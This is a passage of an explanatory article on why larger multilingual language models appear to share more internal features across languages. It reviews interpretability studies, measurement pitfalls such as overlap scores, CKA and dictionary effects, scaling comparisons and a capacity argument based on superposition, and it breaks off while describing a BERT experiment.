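# Why larger language models share more features across languages

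## What does it mean for a model to share a feature across languages?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes many languages with one set of learned numbers. Researchers keep finding components inside such networks that respond to a concept whatever language expresses it, so the networks don't seem to be bundles of separate models, one per language. This sharing wasn't guaranteed, because training only pushes the network to predict the next piece of text. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a larger model shared a greater proportion of these components between languages than a smaller one. Why size should matter depends partly on what counts as "the same component", which one of Anthropic's examples makes fairly concrete.

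### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. They had the model complete a sentence giving the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, it answered correctly in the language of the prompt.

The team found that the model does this with a mixture of shared and separate parts, rather than three unrelated lookups (*small* to *large*, *petit* to *grand*, 小 to 大). Some features (roughly, internal components that each respond to one recognizable thing) respond to smallness and others to the request for an opposite, and most of these are shared across the three prompts. Together they activate features for largeness, which are also shared. In parallel, another group of features tracks the language, for instance by responding to an opening quotation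 mark in French text. The information about meaning and language is combined late in the computation, where features specific to each language turn largeness into the word to print. Of the 27 features the team had sorted into the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three prompts.

A diagram like this remains a hypothesis until someone interferes with the model and gets the result that the diagram predicts. The team made three such swaps:

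- To change the operation, they suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- To change the operand, they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot", in French to the French prompt and in Chinese to the Chinese one.
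- To change the output language, they replaced the early features that track the language. The answer came out in the new language, and its meaning stayed the same.

The inserted features came from an English sentence, so their effect in Chinese would be hard to explain if Chinese had its own machinery for opposites. Still, the team set the features to six times their normal strength for the synonym swap, and the answer changed only at about four times, a threshold that was fairly similar in the three languages. One important step, in which the request for an opposite turns "small" into "large", also runs through a part of the network that their method cannot trace. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The example proves that such a shared circuit exists in one model, but not that most of the model works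 this way.

### Features, and the tools that find them

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes this vector through a stack of *layers*. Each layer adds something to the vector. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between tokens, and another, the feed-forward part, processes each token separately. The model's *width* is the length of the vector, and its *parameters* are the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists a model of 1.7 billion parameters with 28 layers and a width of 2,048, and one of 8 billion parameters with 36 layers and a width of 4,096. Width, depth (the number of layers) and number of parameters together limit a model's *capacity*, which is how much it can represent and compute.

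The vectors inside the network are its *activations*, and a *feature* is a direction in them that stands for one recognizable property or concept of the input. The further a vector extends in the direction for "plural", the more strongly that feature is active. Features are defined as directions rather than single positions in the vector, or "neurons", because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron from earlier work that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

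The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at exact right angles to one another, which is probably far too few for everything that text can be about. It has room for many more directions at *nearly* right angles, but features stored along them interfere slightly, so when one is active, a little of it also shows up along its neighbours.

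Researchers need a tool to pull the overlaid features apart again. A *sparse autoencoder* is one, and it rewrites an activation vector x as a sum over a large dictionary of directions:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x)

Here the vᵢ are the directions in the dictionary, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this input, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the tool fails to reproduce. Training forces almost all the strengths to zero. The dictionary for the smaller of the two Qwen models has about 32,000 entries, of which only 50 or 100 can be active on any token.

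Anthropic used a related tool called a *cross-layer transcoder*, which replaces the feed-forward computation itself with sparse features (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Each feature reads the vector at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one, which makes it easier to follow how one feature drives another. The replacement only approximates the original model. On a small 18-layer model, their best transcoder led to the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded easy ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features.

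So anyone who counts shared features is counting entries in a dictionary that a particular team trained on particular text. An imperfect dictionary can list one concept twice, once per language, or combine two concepts in one entry.

### Three claims under one word

"These languages share a representation" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

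It can mean that *the same feature is active* when the same content appears in two languages. The test is an overlap score. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on diverse topics with their translations, and recorded for each text the set F of features that were active anywhere in it. For a text A and its translation B, at a given layer,

overlap(A, B) = |F(A) ∩ F(B)| / |F(A) ∪ F(B)|

or in words, the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either. The score is harsher than it looks. If each text activates 300 features and they have 150 in common, half of each text's features are shared, but the score is 150/450, one third. It also needs a baseline, since some features (for punctuation, perhaps, or for formal prose) will be active in almost any pair of texts. The team therefore computed the same score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Only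 the excess over that baseline says anything about content.

A weaker claim is that *the geometry is alignable*: the concepts lie in the same arrangement in both languages, so that a rotation would map one arrangement onto the other, though the directions themselves differ. The common test is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let row i of a table X hold the activation vector for sentence i in English, and row i of Y the vector for its translation. After subtracting the average from every column, one computes, in the linear form that *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) writes out,

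CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It compares how similar the English sentences are to one another with how similar their translations are to one another, and as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out, rotating either set leaves it unchanged.

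These two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a layer stored three concepts for English along dimensions 1, 2 and 3, and the same three for French along dimensions 4, 5 and 6. The two languages would have no features in common, so the overlap score would be 0 out of 6, but CKA would be 1, its maximum. A high CKA between languages is therefore compatible with a completely separate copy of every concept in each language, so it doesn't establish that the languages share features.

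The most demanding claim is that *the same feature has the same causal effect* in both languages. Researchers can test this with activation patching, which means copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another and observing how the output changes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to translation prompts, varying the input language, the output language and the concept independently. It measured the probability of the concept's name in each language and found that patching could transfer a concept from one language's prompt to another's. Anthropic's swaps are a similar test, but they use groups of features instead of whole activations.

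Active features often have little effect on the output. In the "small" example, 20 of the 27 multilingual features were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified circuits for all three. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied the signals that set the output language in Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, and found two clearer cases where checking only which features were active would have given the wrong answer. Around the middle of the network, patching a single vector switched 76 to 97% of outputs into English, yet no set of sparse autoencoder features they tried had that effect. For the distinction between Norwegian and Swedish, fifty features captured more than 90% of it, but patching the same position hardly ever changed the language. They patched only the last token of the prompt, so the Norwegian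 signal may act elsewhere.

*Cross-lingual sharing*, strictly defined, means that a model uses the same feature for the same content in two or more languages. To count as used, a feature must have an effect, not just be active. The overlap score is therefore good but incomplete evidence of sharing, and CKA is even weaker evidence.

### Where in the network the sharing happens

Lindsey and colleagues computed the overlap score for each layer. Features near the beginning and end of the network were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were much less so. This makes sense because the first layers must assemble tokens into words and the last layers must turn meaning back into tokens, and tokens mostly differ between languages, especially when the alphabets differ too.

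Other teams have found the same pattern in other models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on different mixtures of languages have language-specific early and late layers and multilingual middle layers. It also reports a shared space even in a small GPT-2 trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. The pattern has held up in models newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-2. For each of 13 languages, the Qwen Team listed the features that respond to toxic text, and the lists overlapped most in the middle layers.

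Qian and Scherrer add causal evidence about when a model determines content and when it chooses the output language. They took reading-comprehension questions that Gemma-3-4B answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the vector at the last token from the successful run into the failing one. Copying at layer 16 left accuracy at 22%, about chance for four options, while copying at layer 17 raised it to 71%. The vector may carry only the letter of the correct option, but in translation, which has no such letter, content also began to transfer at layer 17. The model chose between specific target languages other than English later, mostly at layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at somewhat different depths.

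The middle layers still contain information about which language a text is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over whole sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify which of 200 languages each sentence was in. It did nearly as well in the middle layers as in the first and last, with F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. When they compared parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French, at least 98% were closest to their own language's average, even halfway through the network.

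As Martins and Dunn argue, this challenges a strict division between language-specific and language-agnostic layers, so it is safer to call the middle layers "less language-specific" than "language-neutral". But it need not count against sharing, because a vector can contain both a component that marks the language as Spanish and a component for content that is the same in every language, just as the "small" circuit has separate parts for language and content. A constant offset for each language is enough to separate the languages' average vectors, and CKA, for one, subtracts that offset before comparing representations. Martins and Dunn do not rule out language-agnostic content in these layers, and they tested only one small model.

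### A second case: grammar

The "small" circuit concerns one word pair in three languages. Brinkmann and colleagues studied grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each of two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Llama's training text was more than 90% English, while Aya's developers built it for those 23 languages.

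For every concept and language, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether, say, a sentence contains a plural. They ranked the features by their influence on the probe, using a fast approximation to activation patching, and kept the top 32. Then they compared each concept's lists across languages. The lists overlapped by up to 50%, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. For comparison, the multilingual features of different grammatical concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average.

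Brinkmann and colleagues tested causation by deleting the features that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. The average accuracy of the probes on Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Two languages is a low threshold for calling a feature "multilingual", but deleting only the most widely shared quarter of these features still lowered accuracy to 64%, so the features common to many languages accounted for most of the drop.

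However, researchers add probes to the model, and the model may not use the information a probe reads. So the team also forced one multilingual feature to an extreme value while the model was translating between English, French, German and Turkish, and checked whether the translation changed in tense, gender or number. It often did, mostly without affecting the other concepts. But for some concepts a single feature was not enough, some interventions produced garbled text, and some features that strongly affected the probes had little effect on the translations.

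The amount of sharing is also uncertain because the autoencoders learned their dictionaries from mostly English text. The dictionaries presumably have few entries for features that occur only in, say, Finnish or Korean, and a feature without an entry cannot appear on any list. Brinkmann and colleagues did find that the Llama dictionary reconstructs other languages reasonably well, though it does better on English and French than on Chinese. Shared grammatical features do seem to exist, since their effects in translation are hard to explain otherwise, but the 50% figure depends on the dictionaries as well as the models.

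### Why it matters, and why it might happen

What developers find or fix in one language carries over to another only as far as the two languages share the relevant features. For example, the Qwen Team's toxicity detectors, which used features found in English text, also flagged toxic text well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

According to the *capacity explanation*, languages share features because separate copies would use up scarce capacity. According to the *generalization explanation*, they share features because sharing lets what the model learns in one language improve its predictions in the others. According to the *dominant-language explanation*, the model first develops features for the most frequent language in its training text, then reuses them for the other languages.

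## Do larger models share more, and how good is the evidence?

All three explanations assume that larger models share more features between languages. That is probably true of large, capable models compared with small, weak ones. But the most direct evidence comes from two models that very likely differ in much more than size. A more controlled comparison of two Qwen models found almost no difference in how much they share.

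### Anthropic's two models

Lindsey and colleagues computed the overlap score for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model, using paragraphs that Claude had translated into French and Chinese. This gave them three language pairs, each with its own baseline of unrelated paragraphs.

Haiku's features overlapped more between translations than the smaller model's did. The increase was especially noticeable for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. English and French share many spellings (*nation*, *table*, *information*), so a feature that responds to a string of letters can be active in both texts without representing meaning. English and Chinese texts share little written text apart from numerals and the occasional name, so spelling can hardly explain the increase there.

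According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the larger model shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features across languages compared with the smaller model. Lindsey and colleagues report the scores only in a graph, so it is unclear which layers and language pairs "twice" refers to, or whether it allows for the baseline.

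The baseline score on unrelated paragraphs could change the conclusion. Suppose the smaller model scored 0.25 on translations and 0.10 on unrelated paragraphs, while the larger one scored 0.50 on translations. If the larger model also scored 0.10 on unrelated paragraphs, its excess over the baseline would be 0.40, about 2.7 times the smaller model's 0.15. If it scored 0.35 instead, the excess would be 0.15 in both models, and the larger one would share no more *content* than the smaller one. There is no particular reason to suspect such a rise, but "more than twice" doesn't rule it out.

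It is also unclear what the smaller model was. Lindsey and colleagues describe it only as smaller and "less capable". The likeliest candidate is the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues used to develop the method, because the comparison requires a cross-layer transcoder for each model, and they trained transcoders on that model and on Haiku. If this guess is right, the two models differ in several ways besides size:

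| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining only (predicting text) | Pretraining, then finetuning into an assistant |
| Largest dictionary | 10 million features | 30 million features |
| Text for training that dictionary | About 3 billion tokens of pretraining text | About 16 billion tokens, including finetuning text |
| Penalty for active features | Same for every dictionary size | Higher for larger dictionaries |

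The two models were presumably also trained on different text. A comparison of two models cannot establish a trend, let alone show which of these differences caused the gap.

### What doubling the score would take

Suppose that each of two texts activates 200 features at some layer, and that 80 of these are common to both. The number active in either text is 200 + 200 − 80 = 320, so the score is 80/320 = 0.25. To double it to 0.5, the model needs a number of common features s such that

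s / (400 − s) = 0.5

which gives about 133. So doubling the score takes only two-thirds more shared features.

"Proportion" could also mean the fraction of each text's features that recur in the translation, which is 80/200 = 40% in the example. Doubling that fraction to 80% would require 160 common features and raise the overlap score to 160/240 = 0.67. "More than twice the proportion" therefore describes a much larger change if it refers to this fraction than if it refers to the overlap score. It probably refers to the overlap score, since that is what Lindsey and colleagues measured.

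### How the dictionary changes the answer

The score can also change when the model's activations don't. A larger dictionary often replaces one general feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose it splits 30 of the 80 common features into separate English and Chinese features. Each text still activates 200 features, but only 50 are now common to both, so the score falls by more than 40%, to 50/350 = 0.14.

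Haiku's dictionary was probably the larger of the two, so splitting should have lowered its score, and the real difference between the models might be greater than the measured one. Lindsey and colleagues similarly call the generalization they find "only a lower bound", because two separate features may contribute to the same mechanism. But even if each model's score is a lower bound, the real difference between the models could be smaller than the measured one.

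Feature splitting presumably depends on how large the dictionary is relative to the number of features in the model. Haiku may well have more than three times as many features as the smaller model, in which case its dictionary of 30 million entries would be the coarser one. A coarse dictionary has room mainly for frequent, general features. If it leaves out rare features specific to one language, the denominator shrinks and the score rises. So the bias could raise or lower the score.

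The text used to train the dictionary matters too. Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models were trained mainly on English text, yet they contain features that work across languages. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) reports one such feature in Gemma 2. Strengthening it improved translation in every language setting tested, by 1.00 to 7.46 points on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. This is some evidence that the shared features found by such a dictionary do work across languages. But if the dictionary lacks features specific to Japanese or Arabic, the model will seem to share more features across languages than it does.

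Ready-made dictionaries are therefore a poor basis for comparing model sizes, even within one family. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used dictionaries with 65,000 entries per layer for Gemma 2 2B and 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, it used one with 131,000 entries, learned from multilingual text. Differences in overlap scores between these models could reflect differences in their dictionaries as well as in the models themselves.

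A better approach is to train several dictionaries on each model and check whether the larger model still scores higher with all of them. Anthropic may already have the dictionaries it needs, since Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries with 300,000 to 10 million features on the 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million on Haiku.

### Sharing more, or understanding more Chinese?

Another problem is that a model can share a concept between English and Chinese only if it recognizes the concept in both languages, and no choice of dictionary would fix that.

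A hypothetical small model handles English well and Chinese badly. An English paragraph activates 160 features for its content and 40 that are specific to English. The Chinese translation activates 40 features specific to Chinese but only 60 of the 160 content features, because the model doesn't detect the rest of the content. The model uses the same features as in English for all the content it detects in Chinese, but only 60 of the 240 features active in either language are shared, so it scores 60/240 = 0.25. A larger model with the same tendency to share features but better Chinese activates all 160 content features in both languages and scores 160/240 = 0.67. Its score is more than twice as high only because it is better at Chinese.

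Anthropic's result fits this story well, since the smaller model was less capable and the gain was most noticeable in the pairs with Chinese. But it fits equally well if the smaller model understands Chinese and keeps separate copies of many concepts, which the larger model merges. If larger models merely understand more in their weaker languages, their *tendency* to share features may not grow, and the three explanations would explain only why models share features at all.

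One way to distinguish the two explanations is to look for duplicate features. If the smaller model keeps separate concepts for each language, some of its features should respond to largeness only in Chinese and others only in English. If it merely processes Chinese poorly, the Chinese features should often be missing. Another way is to score only content that the model demonstrably understands in both languages.

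### Two sizes of Qwen

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, come close to the second approach. They gave five models 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, with a usable written solution in each. Two of the models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, belong to the same family and generation.

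They fed each solution back through the model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at each of a range of layers. For every model, the autoencoders had four dictionary entries per dimension of the layer, with at most 128 active on any token. The researchers also trained a second kind of autoencoder with an added reward for similar features across languages, but the figures here come from the ordinary kind. They measured sharing as the fraction of the 128 features that two languages have in common at positions counted back from the end of the solution.

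In the 1.7B model, this fraction was between 11 and 15% in the earliest layers examined and 62% in the last. In the 4B model, it rose from about 15% to 51%. Averaging the figures across layers gives 27% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger, so the larger model shared almost the same fraction of its features despite having more than twice the parameters.

Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether the shared features do the same job in each language. They copied the strengths of these features from one language's run into another's and measured the change in the next-token prediction. If the features were fully interchangeable, the prediction should change little. On average across the layers, the swap changed the most likely token about a quarter of the time in both models. The shift in the predicted probabilities, per swapped feature, was on average less than half as large in the larger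 model. However, most of that gap comes from the earlier layers examined in the 1.7B model, where swaps were unusually disruptive. The larger model's shared features may therefore be somewhat more interchangeable, but the evidence is weak.

The near-tie counts less against Anthropic's finding than it might seem to. The models are close in size, and even the smaller one solved 151 of the 250 problems in all six languages, so neither is a weak model that barely reads Chinese. The larger one solved 202. Each model was scored only on the problems it solved, so the two scores come from different sets of problems. Selecting problems this way controls for understanding, but it could hide a real effect of size if the harder problems are the ones for which only the larger model has shared features.

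The shared features also seem rather modest. Bogdanov and Huang inspected those that recurred most consistently and found features for punctuation at the end of a sentence, phrases that introduce the answer, and steps in the reasoning. The strongest clustered near the point where the reasoning turns into an answer. Two models could easily share features like these across languages to the same extent and still differ in how much they share concepts like largeness.

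The fraction varied widely among the other three models, although all have 3 to 4 billion parameters. It was 4 to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B, 1 to 17% in Phi-3-mini (a Microsoft model) and 87 to 96% in Gemma-3-4B. The Gemma figure is weak evidence of shared meaning, because even *different* problems have about 90% of their features in common in that model. Most of those features evidently don't represent the content of a particular problem. It is therefore hard to conclude much from the ranking of these models.

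Still, if models of the same size can differ this much under one procedure, a twofold difference between two models with different training histories may have little to do with size. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale, but they have only one model from each of the other families, so they cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training data. They call for comparisons within other families, such as Gemma and Llama.

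### Do facts cross between languages more easily in larger models?

Some of the best-controlled evidence about size comes from models' behaviour. If a model represents a fact with features that its languages share, learning the fact in English should let it answer questions about it in Chinese. This tests sharing only indirectly, because a model could fail to retrieve a fact that it represents in a shared form, or succeed through some form of translation.

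In *PREALIGN*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models with 150 million, 400 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The models are tiny by current standards and the results are dated, but the design is unusually clean. Models of every size were trained on the same mix of text, with 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million each of Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian. The researchers then trained the models on English statements of invented facts about invented people. They tested whether each model gave the true statement a higher probability than three false ones in each of the other languages, so guessing would score 25%.

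| Parameters | Chinese | German | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 26.2% | 25.1% | 26.8% | 26.3% |
| 400 million | 37.8% | 39.5% | 36.1% | 37.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6% | 44.1% | 45.5% | 48.0% |

The smallest model transferred almost nothing from English, while the largest transferred a good deal. The training text was the same, so the difference must be due to size, directly or indirectly.

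The larger models were also better at every language, so the largest may have scored higher partly because it understood the questions better. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell from 99.7 to 62.2 in Chinese and from 43.5 to 24.0 in German between the smallest model and the largest. The largest model may also have learned more of the facts in English to begin with, and these scores don't separate failing to learn a fact from failing to carry it over to another language.

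Model size had a smaller effect in another test from the same study. Li and colleagues finetuned the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in the other four languages. The smallest model scored 80.6% in English and averaged 62.1% in the others. The largest scored 84.3% and averaged 68.4%, so the gap narrowed only from 18.5 to 15.9 points. Skills seem to carry over to some extent even in small models, so the facts test doesn't show that a model of 150 million parameters shares nothing across languages.

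Small models can also carry facts across languages with help. Li and colleagues mainly tested a remedy for poor transfer. They taught the model to represent translated words similarly before its main training, and sometimes swapped words for their translations afterwards. With this help, the model with 150 million parameters scored between 51.6 and 57.2% on the facts test, better than the model with 1.3 billion parameters did without it. On a cloned language (English with a separate set of token symbols), the same treatment raised the small model's score from 26.5 to 90.3%. Size therefore seems to affect whether a model finds a shared representation on its own more than whether it has the capacity for one.

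More recent work confirms the direction of the effect in larger models. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCLKTBench*, used real facts that the models could not have seen in training, because they concerned films, music and sports matches from at least six months after each model's training data ended. They continued training a model on documents in one language, then asked it multiple-choice questions in English, Japanese, Mandarin, French and Spanish. Their transfer score answers one objection to the PREALIGN test, because it counts only questions that the model answers correctly in the language of the documents:

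transfer = correct in both languages / correct in the source language

Within each model family, larger models transferred more than smaller ones, but the gains tended to shrink as size increased. Transfer improved clearly with size for films and sports but hardly changed for music, where it was already high. Guo and colleagues interpret this as saturation. Some of it may be an artefact of the scoring, since the score cannot exceed 1 and the better models of 7 to 9 billion parameters already reach about 0.8 on music.

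Differences between model families were again large. Averaged over the three subjects, the score ranged from 0.57 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B, although the two are about the same size. Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than for the European languages. Qwen2.5-7B transferred relatively well into Mandarin, which Guo and colleagues attribute to its exposure to more Chinese text.

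Some of these answers are also easy to transfer between languages. One sample question is about the final score of a baseball game, which is written "5-1" in both English and Japanese. A model has to connect the question with the right game, but it doesn't need a shared concept for the answer. This makes the transfer score a weaker test of shared meaning than it first appears.

### What each comparison holds constant

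Several other things usually change when a model gets larger. Developers tend to train it on more tokens and may change the mix of languages. A new generation may also come with a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokenizer cuts Chinese into more pieces, features have more places to become active, which affects a score that counts any feature active anywhere in a text. The larger model is also usually better at understanding its weaker languages. Researchers need a new dictionary to measure its features, and that dictionary has its own size and sparsity.

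| Comparison | Sizes | Training text | Understanding | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Haiku and a smaller model | Probably different | Not controlled | Probably different in size and sparsity |
| Bogdanov and Huang | 1.7 and 4 billion | Probably similar | Only problems solved in all six languages | Same settings, scaled to width |
| Li and colleagues | 150 million to 1.3 billion | Same make-up | Not controlled | None needed |
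| Guo and colleagues | Several per family | Varies by family | Only facts known in the source language | None needed |

Li and colleagues provide most of the evidence that size itself matters. They varied size almost ninefold and kept the mix of text the same, but they measured which facts cross between languages rather than which features the languages share. Anthropic's comparison does measure features, and in a much more capable model, but it controls for less than the other studies do. The two Qwen models were the best matched in dictionaries and understanding, and size had almost no effect on how much they shared, though the effect might have been small anyway over that range of sizes.

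Controlling for understanding can also remove part of the effect being measured. If sharing features with English makes a model good at Chinese, as in the generalization explanation, then comparing only models that are equally good at Chinese hides some of the effect of size on sharing. It would be better to report the scores both with and without this control.

A more convincing experiment would train models of several sizes on identical text with one tokenizer, fit several dictionaries to each, and compare overlap both on all content and on content that the models handle correctly in both languages. At small scale, this could take little compute. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in 4 to 24 hours on eight GPUs, and Bogdanov and Huang trained all five of their models and the autoencoders in about 60 hours on one GPU. It is unclear whether the result would hold for the largest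 models of 2026, since Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024 and the Qwen models have at most 4 billion parameters.

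## Does limited capacity push a model to share features across languages?

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, stated the capacity explanation as a hypothesis about size. A model with ample parameters could handle each language separately, while one with few parameters has to use them efficiently, so it represents what its languages have in common only once. Written out as an argument, the explanation needs four premises:

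1. A model has limited capacity.
2. Separate copies of a feature for each language take up much more of it than one shared copy.
3. The model has better uses for that capacity, so keeping the copies would make its predictions worse.
4. Training can find the shared arrangement.

The first premise is true of any finite network, but the others are open to doubt. Even a shortage of capacity need not lead to sharing, because a model can also save capacity by leaving features out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews toy networks in which training gives each of the most important features its own dimension, makes others overlap and drops the least important. Similarly, a small multilingual model might never learn a rare Finnish word, rather than represent it with the same features as its English equivalent.

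### What separate copies cost in width

Suppose a model represents 10,000 concepts in five languages. It needs 50,000 features if each language has its own set, but sharing reduces this to 10,000 for the concepts and five to mark the language. The "largeness" and "Spanish" features together replace a separate Spanish feature for largeness. If every feature needed its own dimension, sharing would reduce the required width from 50,000 to 10,005.

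Superposition makes the saving much smaller. Suppose the dictionary contains m features, of which k are active at once, and the model stores them along random directions in a layer of width w. When the model reads one feature, the interference from the active ones is typically of size √(k/w). With m features to read, the model has about m chances to mistake interference for a feature, and the largest of m such values is roughly √(2 ln m) times the typical one. To keep the largest below some threshold t, the model needs

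√(2 ln m) · √(k/w) < t, or w > 2k ln m / t²

So the width grows in proportion to the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the size of the dictionary. Five copies multiply m by five. They leave k unchanged, because most texts are in one language and would activate only that language's copies. The separate copies therefore need

ln 50,000 / ln 10,000 = 10.82 / 9.21 ≈ 1.17

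times the width, or about 17% more. Separate copies for 100 languages would need only 50% more. The shared arrangement also has to keep a language marker active. If 50 concepts are active at once, it has 51 active features instead of 50, and the difference shrinks from 17% to 15%.

How far can one trust the 17%? Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, derived a more exact threshold for random directions and random inputs, which holds in the limit of large k and m. To tell every active feature from every inactive one, a layer needs a width of about

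w = k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

For k = 50, this gives about 2,510 dimensions for 10,000 features and 2,770 for 50,000, an increase of 10%. Other assumptions give a larger increase. Shi and colleagues describe a decoder that searches for a sparse combination of features to explain the activations, for which a width proportional to k ln(m/k) is enough. With 50 active features, five copies would then need 30% more width. A single linear readout that must work for every possible combination of active features needs far more width, roughly in proportion to k² ln m, but five copies add about 17%. All these increases are small compared with the 400% that separate dimensions would require.

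Trained networks don't arrange their features at random, and real text doesn't activate them at random. Features for related topics tend to be active together, which could make interference worse than the formula assumes. However, copies of a concept in different languages are rarely active together, so they can overlap with little interference. Shi and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. A readout that ignores values of the wrong sign makes a mistake only when both features are active. A model could store English and Chinese features for largeness this way with almost no errors, so even 17% may be too high.

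### What they cost in weights

The formulas above cover storing features and reading them back. The model's weights also have to compute each feature from earlier ones, which takes much more capacity.

Shi and colleagues explain a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that a network must be much larger to compute many features than to store them. The network receives a large set of on/off features and must compute n new ones, each active when two particular inputs are both active (roughly as "small" and "opposite" together lead to "large"). Storing the n results takes a width of only about log n, but a network design that can be set to compute any such list of n features needs at least about n log n bits of parameters. If the number of layers and the precision of the weights are fixed, a network of width w can compute at most about w²/log w new features, so the limit grows almost as fast as the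 number of parameters.

If each feature in the example takes one such computation, the five separate copies need

(50,000 × 10.82) / (10,000 × 9.21) ≈ 5.9

times as many bits of parameters as the shared features.

| Resource | Separate copies compared with shared features |
|---|---|
| Width, if every feature has its own dimension | 5 times |
| Width, with superposition | 1.1 to 1.3 times |
| Parameters for computing the features | About 5.9 times |

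The figure of 5.9 is only a rough guide. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to a design that must handle arbitrary lists, and five copies of one computation are far from arbitrary, since the English version and a dictionary largely determine the French one. A specialized network could therefore use fewer parameters. But the obvious way to do this is to convert French words into the same features as English words and run the computation once, which is cross-lingual sharing.

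Sharing facts across languages presumably saves capacity too. A model that learns separately in each of five languages that Canberra is the capital of Australia has to store the association in its weights five times. Sharing doesn't remove all the duplication, because each language still needs weights that turn its tokens into concepts and concepts back into tokens. Suppose this takes 20,000 connections per language, and the model also stores 100,000 facts about its concepts, using one connection for each. Separate copies need 5 × 120,000 = 600,000 connections, while sharing needs 5 × 20,000 + 100,000 = 200,000, a third as many. If the model stores only 10,000 facts, the totals are 150,000 and 110,000, and sharing saves about a quarter. The saving therefore depends on how many facts the model stores relative to the size of its vocabularies.

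A model therefore has to economize mainly on weights, and much less on directions. This also explains why economizing would lead it to share *meanings* across languages. If it only had to save width, it could use one direction for largeness in English and for justice in Chinese, as long as later layers took the language into account. But then it could not use the same weights to compute the opposite of "small" in both languages. The most plausible version of the capacity explanation is that languages share features because they share the computations that use them. This fits the "small" circuit and the concentration of sharing in the middle layers, but other explanations do too. The third premise therefore needs its own evidence, ideally from an experiment that varies how scarce capacity is.

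### A small and a large BERT

Dufter and Schütze ran such an experiment in 2020, with models that are tiny by current standards. They used BERT, an early language model from Google that learns by filling in hidden words, and trained it jointly on English and a cloned language. The English text was an easy-to-read New Testament with 17,000 sentences. To make the clone, they added 2,048 to every token's ID number, so the two languages had the same sentences but no words in common.

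The small model had a width of 64 and fewer than a million parameters. The large one had BERT's standard width of 768, so the weight matrices in its layers were 144 times as large. The large model should have had plenty of room to learn two languages separately from a text of 228,000 words.

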